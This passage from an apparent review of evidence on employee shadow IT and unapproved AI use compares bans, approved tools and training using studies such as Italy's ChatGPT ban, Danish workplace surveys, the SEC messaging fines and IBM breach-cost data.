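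Györy and colleagues describe how employees of Napa County, California, insisted on using personal devices despite local, state and federal rules about data. The county's security chief could have enforced a ban but chose to make the devices compliant by installing a software layer that gave them secure access. Good Technology, which sold the software, claims that the county became more productive, cut its costs and stayed within the rules, but there was no comparison with a similar county that had enforced a ban.

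No published study appears to have compared the number of breaches among similar groups of employees under a ban, open permission and managed access. Most research on BYOD covers attitudes and habits instead. Downer and Bhattacharya (2022), in *BYOD Security*, surveyed employees of Australian businesses about their awareness of mobile security measures and their responses to them. Such work matters because a container for work data protects only the people who agree to use it. But self-reports can't show how many leaks a container prevented, particularly if nobody noticed the leaks that occurred without one.

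The Dutch firm enforced some rules and not others, which allows a rough comparison. It refused access to phones that lacked its management software, and 76% of respondents reported no use of private devices or personal email for work. It only discouraged people from installing unapproved software, and almost two-thirds of respondents installed some for client projects. Enforcement may explain some of the difference, but need may too, since the firm's laptops and phones probably met most people's hardware needs, while its approved applications left some software needs unmet.

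Enforcing a rule on one device can also lead people to use another. A manager at the firm told van Acken and colleagues that when a website is blocked, people switch to a phone where it isn't. Others forwarded work email to personal accounts. A container on the phone doesn't stop a cloud agent that connects directly to the company's mail server.

### Why employees break security rules

Security rules take time and effort, and most of the benefit goes to the employer. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow such rules. They propose that each person is willing to put only limited effort into compliance. Every password change and approval form uses up some of that willingness, and once it runs out, the person starts looking for ways around the rules.

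On this account, an employer can't judge a ban on agents separately from its other rules. An analyst who already struggles with six security procedures may ignore a seventh that would have seemed reasonable on its own. The approved agent also uses up some of the analyst's tolerance for inconvenience. If it asks for permission before every action, the analyst may go back to OpenClaw or approve everything without reading it. Seventeen interviews can suggest this mechanism but can't measure how much inconvenience anyone will accept, which varies from person to person.

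Employees who stop following official security rules may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational and found that some people who thought they couldn't comply had devised their own precautions. An analyst using OpenClaw, for example, might give it copies of the emails it needs instead of access to the whole mailbox. Security departments usually don't know about such precautions, which may be weaker than they seem. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend studying them to learn what workable rules would look like. This is sensible advice, but the interviews don't show that companies that follow it have fewer breaches.

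Punishment is the other obvious way to change behaviour. In deterrence theory, people weigh the benefit of breaking a rule against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Suppose the analyst considers the penalty for running OpenClaw as bad as losing 200 hours. With a 10% chance of getting caught each year, the expected penalty is 20 hours, far less than the 140 hours the agent saves. At 80%, it is 160 hours, and the agent is no longer worthwhile. Real employees don't calculate this precisely, but the example shows why a severe penalty may accomplish little when the employer can't see who is breaking the rule.

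Surveys disagree about whether the likelihood of detection or the severity of punishment matters more. Herath and Rao (2009), in *Encouraging Information Security Behaviors in Organizations*, surveyed 312 employees at 77 organizations. Those who thought violations were likely to be detected had stronger intentions to comply, while those who expected harsher penalties had weaker ones. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, found that the severity of punishment deterred people more than its certainty did.

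Meta-analyses find that sanctions have some effect on compliance with security rules. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 quantitative studies and found that rewards and punishments had a relatively weak connection with compliance, while personal attitudes, norms and beliefs were more important. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) also found an overall effect of sanctions, which was stronger for malicious behaviour. An employee who installs an AI agent to finish a report sooner is usually not malicious, so sanctions may deter them less than they deter someone stealing data.

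Well-meaning employees who break rules find it easy to excuse themselves. *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence* (Silic, Barlow and Back, 2017) examined the excuses people use to ease their guilt about shadow IT. Across four organizations, the excuse that predicted both intended and actual use was the "metaphor of the ledger", the feeling that one's good work has earned the right to bend a rule.

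Much of this research measures what people say they intend to do. Evidence on actual behaviour is scarcer, but some of it favours enforcement. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that detected theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing employees behaved differently, not because they were replaced. The restaurants had always forbidden stealing, but the software made staff more likely to get caught. Stealing is harder to justify than using a convenient tool, and employers may struggle to detect AI agents as reliably as the software detected suspicious bills. Still, the result is good evidence against the idea that employees will always get around a rule.

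### Unrecorded messages at banks

Large American financial firms have forbidden a popular technology and failed to enforce the rule. US brokers must keep records of messages about their business so that regulators can investigate fraud and other misconduct. Banks therefore told employees not to discuss business on apps such as WhatsApp, whose messages the banks couldn't archive, but many employees did it anyway on their own phones.

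In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and $75 million to the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The SEC's announcement, *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, describes the practices as firm-wide and not hidden within the company. Managing directors and other supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy broke it themselves.

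The SEC then looked at messages on the personal phones of employees at other firms. It found the same behaviour at all 16 firms it penalized in September 2022, again including senior staff. Four of the largest rounds of fines were:

| Date | Firms | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $393 million |

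The derivatives regulator added penalties of about $710 million in September 2022 and $260 million in August 2023. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms since the first case and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

This is strong evidence that a written ban can fail for years, even in an industry with large compliance departments and a legal duty to keep records. Clients liked WhatsApp, supervisors used it, and employers could see little of what happened on private phones. The evidence doesn't show what share of employees broke the rule. The SEC's list also includes only firms that it caught or that came forward, so a bank whose ban worked wouldn't appear on it.

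Regulators imposed the fines for missing records and failed supervision, so the fines don't measure harm to clients either. A bank could owe millions for being unable to produce innocent messages. For the question of agents, the case is therefore mainly about visibility. It shows that hidden use can be expensive in itself when the law requires records. A company without such a duty would face less of this cost.

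After the first fines, many firms offered a sanctioned channel. Message-archiving software gives employees a work number or account for texting clients, including those on WhatsApp, and copies each message to the employer's records. Employees keep most of the convenience that made the forbidden apps popular. An approved AI agent with logs would work on the same principle.

The effect of the archived channels is hard to isolate because firms introduced them while also tightening enforcement. Morgan Stanley, for example, cut the pay of employees who had used unapproved apps, in some cases by more than $1 million. Regulators were also checking phones, so employees had several new reasons to change their behaviour. Even so, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed 11 wholesale banks in 2025, it found continuing breaches, including among senior staff. Banks had also become better at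 looking for breaches, so recent counts can't be compared with those from before the fines.

### The UK guidance on shadow IT

*Shadow IT*, guidance published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2023, attributes most shadow IT to employees who are struggling to complete a task with the approved tools. It recommends finding out what they need and giving them a quick, simple way to request it. It also recommends technical measures, including an inventory of equipment and controls on which devices can join the network.

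The centre advises against blaming or punishing people found using shadow IT, because their colleagues will then hide their own use. This advice fits what van Acken and colleagues heard about fear of punishment, but it comes from experts and not from a trial. It also seems to conflict with evidence that employees respond to the threat of detection.

The conflict is smaller if an employer is more lenient with people who report themselves than with people who hide violations. The SEC did this with Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank whose staff had also used unapproved messaging. Qatalyst reported the violations itself, cooperated and fixed the problem, and in September 2024 the SEC settled the case without a fine. An employer could promise not to punish anyone who registers an unapproved agent by a certain date, and start enforcing its ban afterwards. The promise would work better if those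 employees could move their work to an approved agent, since otherwise registering would mean giving up the three hours saved every Monday.

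## Experiments and natural experiments on banning AI tools

A few studies compare people under an AI ban with similar people who are free to use the same tools. They cover a national ban in Italy, an experiment with Norwegian students, and workplace policies in Denmark. All concern the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's agents. The studies provide evidence on who keeps using AI under a ban and on the ban's downsides, but not on how much harm it prevents, because none of them measured security incidents.

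### Italy's ChatGPT ban and programmers' output

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block took effect the next day and lasted until late April. The announcement was sudden and other European countries kept their access, which made the ban a good natural experiment. But the ban covered only ChatGPT, so programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. They could also reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country.

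Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, before the ban had ended. They tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. They attributed the drop to developers spending the time getting around the block.

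The 50% figure covers only software releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of users who listed a company or other organization on their profile published a release. After the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other two countries. Three broader measures of the same users' activity didn't change significantly. Users who listed no organization showed no significant change on any measure.

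A year later the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses more data and measures output differently.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Working days compared | 2 before, 2 after | 4 before, 4 after |
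| Main measures of output | Software releases | Several kinds of productive action, and accepted code changes |
| How the users are divided | By whether they list an organization | By whether they joined before 2017 |

In the new analysis, the ban had no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two business days. Project owners also accepted more of their code. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

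To explain why beginners did better without ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it gave them faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also consider a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was a distraction.

The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. The 2023 analysis had already found no significant change in the broad measures, and the 2024 one groups releases with other productive actions. The earlier fall in releases came mainly from users who had joined before 2016 or had few followers. The fall among early joiners fits the later finding that only experienced users lost something. The fall among users with few followers fits it less well, since having few followers may be a sign of less skill. Releases are also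 so rare that comparing two days with two other days can easily mislead.

People still quote the 50% figure as the loss from banning AI, although Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced it. Their newer results need some caution too. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, the experienced users' loss was no longer statistically significant, but the beginners' gain in accepted code still was. The gain also passed two checks in which the researchers pretended that the ban had happened a week earlier or in the week before Easter 2022. But it is probably weak evidence about agents in late 2026, which make far fewer programming errors than ChatGPT did in April 2023. A beginner who lost access to one today would be more likely to get less done.

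### Getting around the Italian ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky kept the evidence that Italians got around the ban in their 2024 paper, with the same figures as in the first one, but they moved it to an appendix and called it tentative. Like the Oregon study, their analysis uses a synthetic control, built from data on other European Union countries. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale where 100 is the highest level in the period. The average rise over the week was 21 points.

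Searching for a VPN doesn't mean using one, so the researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Tor has publicly listed entry points and unlisted ones, called bridges, which are harder for a website to block. The number of people in Italy using bridges rose by about 9% during the week, while use of the listed entry points hardly changed. This is consistent with people trying to reach a service that blocked Italian connections. But the data cover all Tor use in Italy, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users got around the ban.

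Because many organizations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that people mostly used them on private devices and at home. An employer that blocked ChatGPT in the office would have had little chance of noticing this use. However, Italians had less reason to obey this ban than employees have to obey their employer, because the authority's case was against OpenAI and someone who opened ChatGPT through a VPN at home wasn't risking their job.

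### Financial analysts and share prices during the ban

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, provide better evidence about how the Italian ban affected use at work. They compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Using software that detects AI-written text, they found that the Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. The Italian analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts.

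The design is strong because both groups were following the same companies, so company news can't easily explain the difference. Detection software makes many mistakes, but they could produce this result only if they changed in Italy at the moment of the ban. The ban therefore seems to have reduced professional use of AI, even though people could get around it with a VPN. The drop in the number of forecasts suggests the ban also had a downside, although the forecasts weren't necessarily worse.

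Some readers may be more familiar with a figure from this study's earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. A university news release, *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), reports that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the month of the ban. Newer and smaller companies did worse than larger, established ones.

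The 8.7% fall is too large to be a plausible estimate of what the companies lost by going without ChatGPT for a month. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by about 0.4%, while a fall of 8.7% equals 21 months of profit. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter regulation, or something else may have hurt the same Italian industries that month. An employer can't use the figure to estimate the cost of its own ban.

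### A randomized experiment on students' intentions

The Italian studies measure average effects, but a ban can affect people very differently. *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) tested this in an anonymous survey of 595 students at a Norwegian business school, using an analysis plan published in advance.

Each student read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy in which the professor, at random, either explicitly allowed or explicitly forbade ChatGPT. The student then said how likely they were to use ChatGPT throughout the course. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely". The last column shows the drop under the ban as a percentage of the share who would use it with permission.

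| | ChatGPT allowed | ChatGPT forbidden | Share deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 24% |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 45% |

Each student read a randomly chosen version, so the rule caused the difference in answers between the columns. Men and women gave similar answers when the professor allowed ChatGPT, but the ban deterred almost twice as large a share of the women as of the men. Differences in how much the students liked, trusted or had used AI didn't explain this gap. Carvajal and colleagues suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules.

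Among men and women combined, the ban deterred about a third of would-be users, roughly the break-even rate in the earlier example. But the students were only reporting their intentions, and they might behave differently with a deadline approaching. The description mentioned no penalty or way of catching anyone, so the experiment tested something like a ban without enforcement. An employer that monitors its laptops might deter more people.

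The experiment also compared a ban with explicit permission, whereas most employers start with no stated policy. Asked about their actual habits, 75.7% of men and 60.7% of women in the same group of students said they used AI tools at least occasionally. Most of the students answered before the school published its AI policy in December 2023. Both figures are lower than intended use under permission, though the questions differed too much for a precise comparison. A ban may therefore reduce use by less than the table suggests if the employer previously had no policy.

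The women with the best school grades reacted most strongly to the ban, while men reacted about equally whatever their grades. These women were also good at using ChatGPT. In a separate task, students wrote a prompt meant to make ChatGPT name an optical illusion. Among students in the top fifth for grades, women succeeded 46% of the time and men 39%. These results are less reliable than the main ones, because only 328 students gave their grades and the comparison was unplanned.

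If workplace bans also deter the most conscientious people first, the remaining users will be riskier on average, even if none of them hides anything. Suppose a company has 200 careful agent users, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing an incident, and 200 careless ones, each with a 3% chance. It can expect eight incidents a year. If a ban deters 150 of the careful users and 50 of the careless ones, the number of users halves, but expected incidents fall only to five a year. Carvajal and colleagues didn't measure carelessness, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to assume that harm falls as fast as use.

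### Bans and actual use in Danish workplaces

The best evidence on what employees do under different policies comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on surveys of people in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including software developers, lawyers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024. The paper also uses official records to check what happened to users' pay and working hours after ChatGPT appeared.

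By then, about 43% of these workers had an employer that encouraged chatbots, 21% had one that allowed them, and 6% had one that forbade them. Some 13% said their employer had no policy, and 18% didn't know what the policy was. Bans were more persistent in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, or where accuracy is especially important, such as law.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reports that a ban was associated with use falling to roughly a third of the baseline rate. It also reports that 47% of workers whose employers didn't encourage chatbots had used one for work, compared with 83% of those whose employers did. The 47% figure includes workplaces that allowed chatbots, banned them or had no policy. Depending on the baseline, about 16% to 21% of workers under a ban had used a chatbot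 for work at some point.

This is good evidence that bans can reduce use, and that some use continues despite them. The two-thirds reduction is much larger than the Norwegian students predicted for themselves. It also exceeds the 58% reduction that a ban needed in the earlier example to produce fewer incidents than a sanctioned channel.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. People may not admit in a survey that they broke a rule, which would make bans look more effective than they are. But the survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, so its count included people who had stopped when the ban began. Employers with bans may also have already had less need for chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in the same occupation and of similar age and experience, but nobody assigned the policies at random. The survey also didn't separate written bans from technical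 blocks.

The Danish data support the students' answers in one respect, since about 80% of the usual gap between men's and women's chatbot use remained under bans, even though total use was only a third as high. Outside workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the gap was 12 percentage points. If bans shrank it to about 10 points while average use fell to around 20%, roughly 25% of men and 15% of women were still using chatbots.

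These workers probably lost fairly little by obeying a ban at the time. Humlum and Vestergaard found that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about 45 hours a year for someone who works 1,600. The analyst with OpenClaw saves three times as much. In the 2026 version, they found no average effect of chatbot use larger than 2% on pay or recorded hours. Agents can take over whole tasks, so workers would probably lose more under a ban on agents than they did under a ban on the chatbots of 2024.

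### Encouragement, approved tools and training

Employers can also raise chatbot use considerably. The 2026 version compares similar workers in the same occupations by what their employers did to support chatbots. The table shows the share who had used one for work.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the measures below | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
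| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose even faster, from 7% with no support to 28% with all three measures. Humlum and Vestergaard call these comparisons descriptive, because employers may encourage chatbots where staff already like them. The differences persisted when they controlled for each company's age, size and productivity, and when they used coworkers' reports of the policy. In a trial they cite, Dillon and colleagues offered Microsoft's Copilot to randomly chosen workers. Take-up depended heavily on which firm people worked for, which suggests that access to an approved tool isn't enough to get people to use it.

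Employers that encourage AI use don't always provide a safe way to do it. In Denmark, 39% of employers that encouraged chatbots had no company chatbot, so their staff presumably used public ones. Training may do more for safety than encouragement does. Workers whose employers had trained them were especially likely to do tasks such as checking that AI use is ethical and legal, though the survey can't show whether this prevented any leaks.

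The Danish rates can replace some of the guesses in the earlier example of a company with 400 agent users. If those 400 correspond to the 41% in the table, providing an approved tool would raise the number of users to 556, and all three measures would raise it to 907. A ban that cut use to a third would leave 133. The table below uses the same incident rates as the example and the same share of users who stay outside the channel.

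| Policy | Users | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 8.0 |
| Ban | 133 | 4.0 |
| Approved tool without encouragement or training | 556 | 4.0 |
| Approved tool with encouragement and training | 907 | 6.6 |

The ban and the quietly introduced tool lead to the same number of incidents, but the tool lets more than four times as many people use an agent. Encouragement and training add another 351 users and 2.6 incidents. The calculation assumes that training has no effect on safety, which is probably too pessimistic.

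It is too optimistic in another way, because it leaves out how often people use the tool. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users with no support from their employer used one every day, compared with 30% of those with all three kinds of support. If heavier use doubled the approved agent's incident rate to 1%, the last row would rise to 10.4 incidents, more than with no rule. An employer that promotes its agent heavily therefore needs tighter limits on what the agent can do than one that only makes it available.

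## Surveys and monitoring data on unapproved AI use

The Danish survey is unusual because it recorded both employers' policies and employees' behaviour. Most other figures on unapproved AI use come from surveys that don't ask about employers' policies, or from monitoring software that covers only company systems. Companies that sell security or monitoring products produced most of these figures.

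### How many employees use unapproved AI

The largest survey, which is mainly academic, was run by Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues with the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Over 32,000 were workers. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, and a third used it at least weekly. TechInformed reports that nearly half admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT.

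Breaking a policy differs from using an unapproved tool. An employee can break the rules by pasting a client list into an approved chatbot, and someone whose employer has no rules on AI can use an unapproved tool without breaking any.

Vendors ask more directly about unapproved tools in their surveys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shadow AI* (2025) reports a survey by 1Password, which sells password-management software, and ITPro's *Almost a third of workers are covertly using AI at work* covers one by Ivanti, which sells software for managing company devices. Other surveys come from BlackFog, which sells protection against data leaks, and UpGuard, which published *The State of Shadow AI* and which CIO Dive describes as a vendor of risk monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a survey for Wolters Kluwer, which sells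 AI to hospitals. The research firm IDC (2025) asked employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa about free tools.

| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 health-care staff | Having used an unauthorized AI tool | 17% |
| 1Password | 5,000 workers | Having used an unauthorized AI tool | 27% |
| IDC | Employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Using free AI tools at work | 39% |
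| Ivanti | Office workers | Using AI tools their employer doesn't provide | Almost half |
| BlackFog | Workers | Using AI tools their employer hasn't sanctioned | 49% |
| UpGuard | 1,000 employees | Using unapproved AI tools | 81% |

The newest estimate, from June 2026, is that two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools (Hale 2026, *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*). These surveys should not be read as a trend, because their results depend on wording. BlackFog's 58%, reported in TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?*, includes people who use free public tools instead of the company's own. The 57% in the Wolters Kluwer headline combines the 17% who had used an unauthorized tool with the 40% who had only encountered one.

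UpGuard's 81% is probably a share of AI users, not of all employees. CIO Dive reports that just under 20% of UpGuard's respondents used only approved AI tools. The two groups make up nearly the whole sample, so it can include very few people who don't use AI. Pew found that only 38% of employed American adults used chatbots for work tasks in February 2026. If 81% of those people used unapproved tools, that would be about 31% of all workers, close to 1Password's 27%. The calculation is rough because UpGuard's survey was international and covered more than chatbots, but it suggests that the two vendors' findings differ less than their headline figures do.

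BlackFog's sample also seems to consist mostly of keen users. About 86% of its respondents used AI for work at least weekly, compared with a third of the workers in the Melbourne study. AI use grew between the two surveys, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

Few of these surveys distinguish unapproved tools from forbidden ones. If a company has never published a list of approved tools, its employees may call everything they use unapproved. The free tools counted in IDC's survey include some that employers are happy for people to use. The share of employees who knowingly break a ban on AI must be much smaller than the figures in the table, because most employers don't have a ban. In Denmark, only 6% of the workers surveyed said their employer had one.

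None of the figures in the table counts agents separately. An employee who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email and one who connects OpenClaw to a mailbox would both count as using an unapproved AI tool, although the second creates far more risk. The figures may therefore overstate how many employees were running unsanctioned agents at the time. They may also be a poor guide to how many do now, because all the surveys predate the launch of Muse and Dots as mass products.

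### How many employees hide their use

Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* reports that more than half of workers in the Melbourne study admitted to concealing their use of AI. They often did this by presenting AI output as their own work, which an employee can do even with an approved tool. Other surveys used a narrower measure. Okta's *How to transform shadow AI into innovation and empowerment* cites one by the payroll company Gusto in which 45% of American workers had used AI on the job without telling their employer. In Ivanti's survey, nearly a third kept their use secret.

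The Melbourne figure for concealment covers workers under every kind of policy. If bans are anywhere near as rare elsewhere as they are in Denmark, most of the workers who hid their AI use were not under a ban. Vendors nonetheless often present concealment as a result of bans. One vendor, Cognetryx, puts the figure at 57% and uses it to argue that blocking AI leads people to use it secretly.

Ivanti's respondents gave reasons that fit this. Of those asked, 36% liked having a secret advantage, three in ten worried about losing their job, and more than a quarter didn't want people to question their ability. The survey doesn't show whether a ban would add to these motives, because it didn't compare people under a ban with people who weren't.

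### Reported use under different policies

None of the vendors' surveys compares use under a ban with use under other policies as well as the Danish data, in which use under a ban was about a third of the usual rate. Several surveys do ask about reactions to a restriction, but their publishers tend to emphasize the people who resist. UpGuard found that 45% of workers find ways to reach blocked applications and concludes that blocking fails. In a survey by the software company Software AG, cited by TechRadar, 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. Both results, like those of Cerby's survey on forbidden applications, are compatible with a restriction deterring some people.

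In BlackFog's survey, 63% of employees considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option. This is an opinion about a hypothetical case, and it doesn't show how many of them would switch to an approved tool if the company provided one.

Some employees use unauthorized AI tools even when they have approved ones. ManageEngine, which sells IT-management software, surveyed 350 professionals in the United States and Canada and reports that unauthorized use is the norm despite formal guidelines and sanctioned tools. In a survey for Wolters Kluwer (2026), 24% of the care providers who had used unauthorized tools said their main reason was that these worked better than the approved ones. This matches the complaint that van Acken and colleagues heard most often at a Dutch firm.

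In the 1Password survey, 73% of workers said their company encouraged experiments with AI, and 27% had used an unauthorized tool. These percentages are consistent with unauthorized use being confined almost entirely to companies that don't encourage AI, but also with it being equally common everywhere. Finding out how policy and use are related requires asking the same people about both.

One American survey compares organizations by the maturity of their AI governance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare* reports that front-line workers were 30% less likely to use shadow AI every week where governance was mature. The numbers appear to come from a Black Book Market Research survey, described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), of 136 front-line workers, 39% of whom used general AI tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly. If half of them worked at places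 with mature governance, a 30% difference would mean weekly use of about 32% in that group and 46% in the other. The margin of error on that 14-point gap would be about 16 points, so chance alone could explain it. Mature governance can also include bans, approved tools, training or all three, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

In the same hospital survey, 17% of the people who used shadow AI said they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said this was rare but some might slip through. Among leaders, 54% were at least somewhat confident that most AI use in their organization went through official channels.

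### What monitoring software counts

Monitoring software records what employees do, so its data don't depend on their memory or honesty. But vendors count different things, and what they count affects how alarming the results look.

*Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) reports data from Reco, which sells software for discovering AI tools and agents. It found that 80% of AI tools operated without IT oversight and that small companies averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. Both figures count tools rather than people or tasks, so a chatbot that the whole company uses counts the same as a meeting assistant that one person tried once. The ratio probably also makes small companies look worse than large ones, because the number of different tools grows more slowly than the number of staff. For example, a firm with 50 employees and 20 tools would have 400 per 1,000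 employees, while one with 5,000 employees and 500 tools would have 100.

Canale and Soulis cite a discovery vendor's figure that about half of developers had an MCP server installed. This is still the closest thing to a count of agents, but it doesn't distinguish an unused server from one that connects an agent to the company's main database.

The same vendor estimates that security teams can see about a third of the AI in use, but this figure has two opposing biases. A vendor can estimate what a security team misses only by comparing the team's records with what its own product finds, so the estimate leaves out anything that both miss, such as an agent on an employee's home computer. The true share could therefore be lower than a third. But companies that buy a discovery product probably already suspected a problem, so security teams at other companies may see a larger share.

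According to TechRadar, BlackFog found that 99% of organizations have no way of measuring shadow AI, but this is hard to believe. In a large 2025 IBM study, 37% of organizations had AI governance policies, and 34% of those regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. So about 13% of organizations in the study at least tried to measure it. All the organizations in the study had recently suffered a data breach, so they are unlikely to be much better run than average.

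Netskope, which sells software that inspects traffic between employees and online services, counts a data-policy violation when someone sends an AI tool material that the company's rules treat as sensitive, such as source code or patient records. The count depends on the rules as much as on employees' behavior, so a company that adds a rule about source code will have more violations even if nobody changes what they do. The software can't count what people type into a private phone, and a violation isn't necessarily a leak that hurt anyone.

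According to Netskope data reported by Cognetryx, the use of personal AI accounts at work fell from 82% to 32% within a year as health-care organizations introduced their own managed AI platforms, while the use of managed AI rose from 12% to 56%. This is some of the better evidence that approved tools draw people away from unapproved ones, because it comes from recorded traffic. But it has no comparison group, and organizations may have blocked personal accounts at the same time.

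The number of people using personal accounts may also have fallen much less than the percentage did. If the percentages are shares of AI users, an organization with 100 AI users at the start of the year had 82 using personal accounts. At the end of the year, when the share was 32%, it would still have had 82 if its total number of AI users had grown to about 256. Some growth of this kind is likely, since approved tools raised total use considerably in the Danish results.

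### IBM's figures on the cost of breaches

Vendors who want to show that shadow AI does damage, such as Reco in *The State of Shadow AI Report*, usually say that it adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. The number comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organizations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organizations with a lot of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the research and analysed the results.

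The report also gives a smaller difference, with breaches where there had been a security incident involving shadow AI costing $4.63 million on average, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. Journalists have mixed up the two comparisons. VentureBeat (2025) described $4.63 million as nearly 16% more than the overall average of $4.44 million, when it is about 4% more. TechRadar attributed the $670,000 to a different company, Netwrix.

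IBM (2026) published a new edition in July 2026, based on 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Its announcement does not update the $670,000 comparison, which Adebayo was still quoting in September. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports the edition's other shadow AI figures, which rose sharply. The last two rows of the table are derived from the first three.

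| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average breach cost at those organizations | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost at the other organizations | $4.39 million | $4.69 million |
| Difference | $0.24 million | $0.70 million |

On these figures, the cost gap between organizations with and without shadow AI incidents nearly tripled in a year. But neither edition shows that shadow AI caused the higher costs, because IBM examined each of 30 cost factors in isolation, without adjusting for the many other ways the two groups may differ.

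Location alone could produce a gap of this size. In the 2025 edition, American organizations made up 11% of the sample and had average costs of $10.22 million, which implies an average of about $3.73 million for everyone else. IBM doesn't report what share of each group was American, but if it was 16% of the organizations with a lot of shadow AI and 6% of the rest, the first group's average would be about $650,000 higher even if shadow AI had no effect on costs.

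Poor security in general is another possible cause. Organizations with very complex security systems had breaches that cost $740,000 more than others, and those with a severe shortage of security staff paid $1.57 million more. An IT department that is short of people and struggling with dozens of systems will probably also fail to notice unapproved AI, so the same weakness could explain both the shadow AI and the expensive breach.

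The causation could even run backwards. A company that suffers a very expensive breach will investigate it thoroughly, which makes it more likely to discover an employee's unapproved chatbot, while a company with a cheap breach may never look. In 2025, 11% of organizations weren't sure whether they'd had a shadow AI incident.

The survey also asked only whether the organization had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, so a yes doesn't establish that shadow AI led to the breach whose cost IBM reports. The rise from 20% to 43% may partly reflect wider use of AI and more managers knowing the term "shadow AI". Better auditing is a less likely explanation, because ComplexDiscovery reports that regular audits for unsanctioned AI became less common between the two editions. Ponemon used a different sample for each edition and selected neither at random, so it isn't possible to calculate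 a margin of error for the change.

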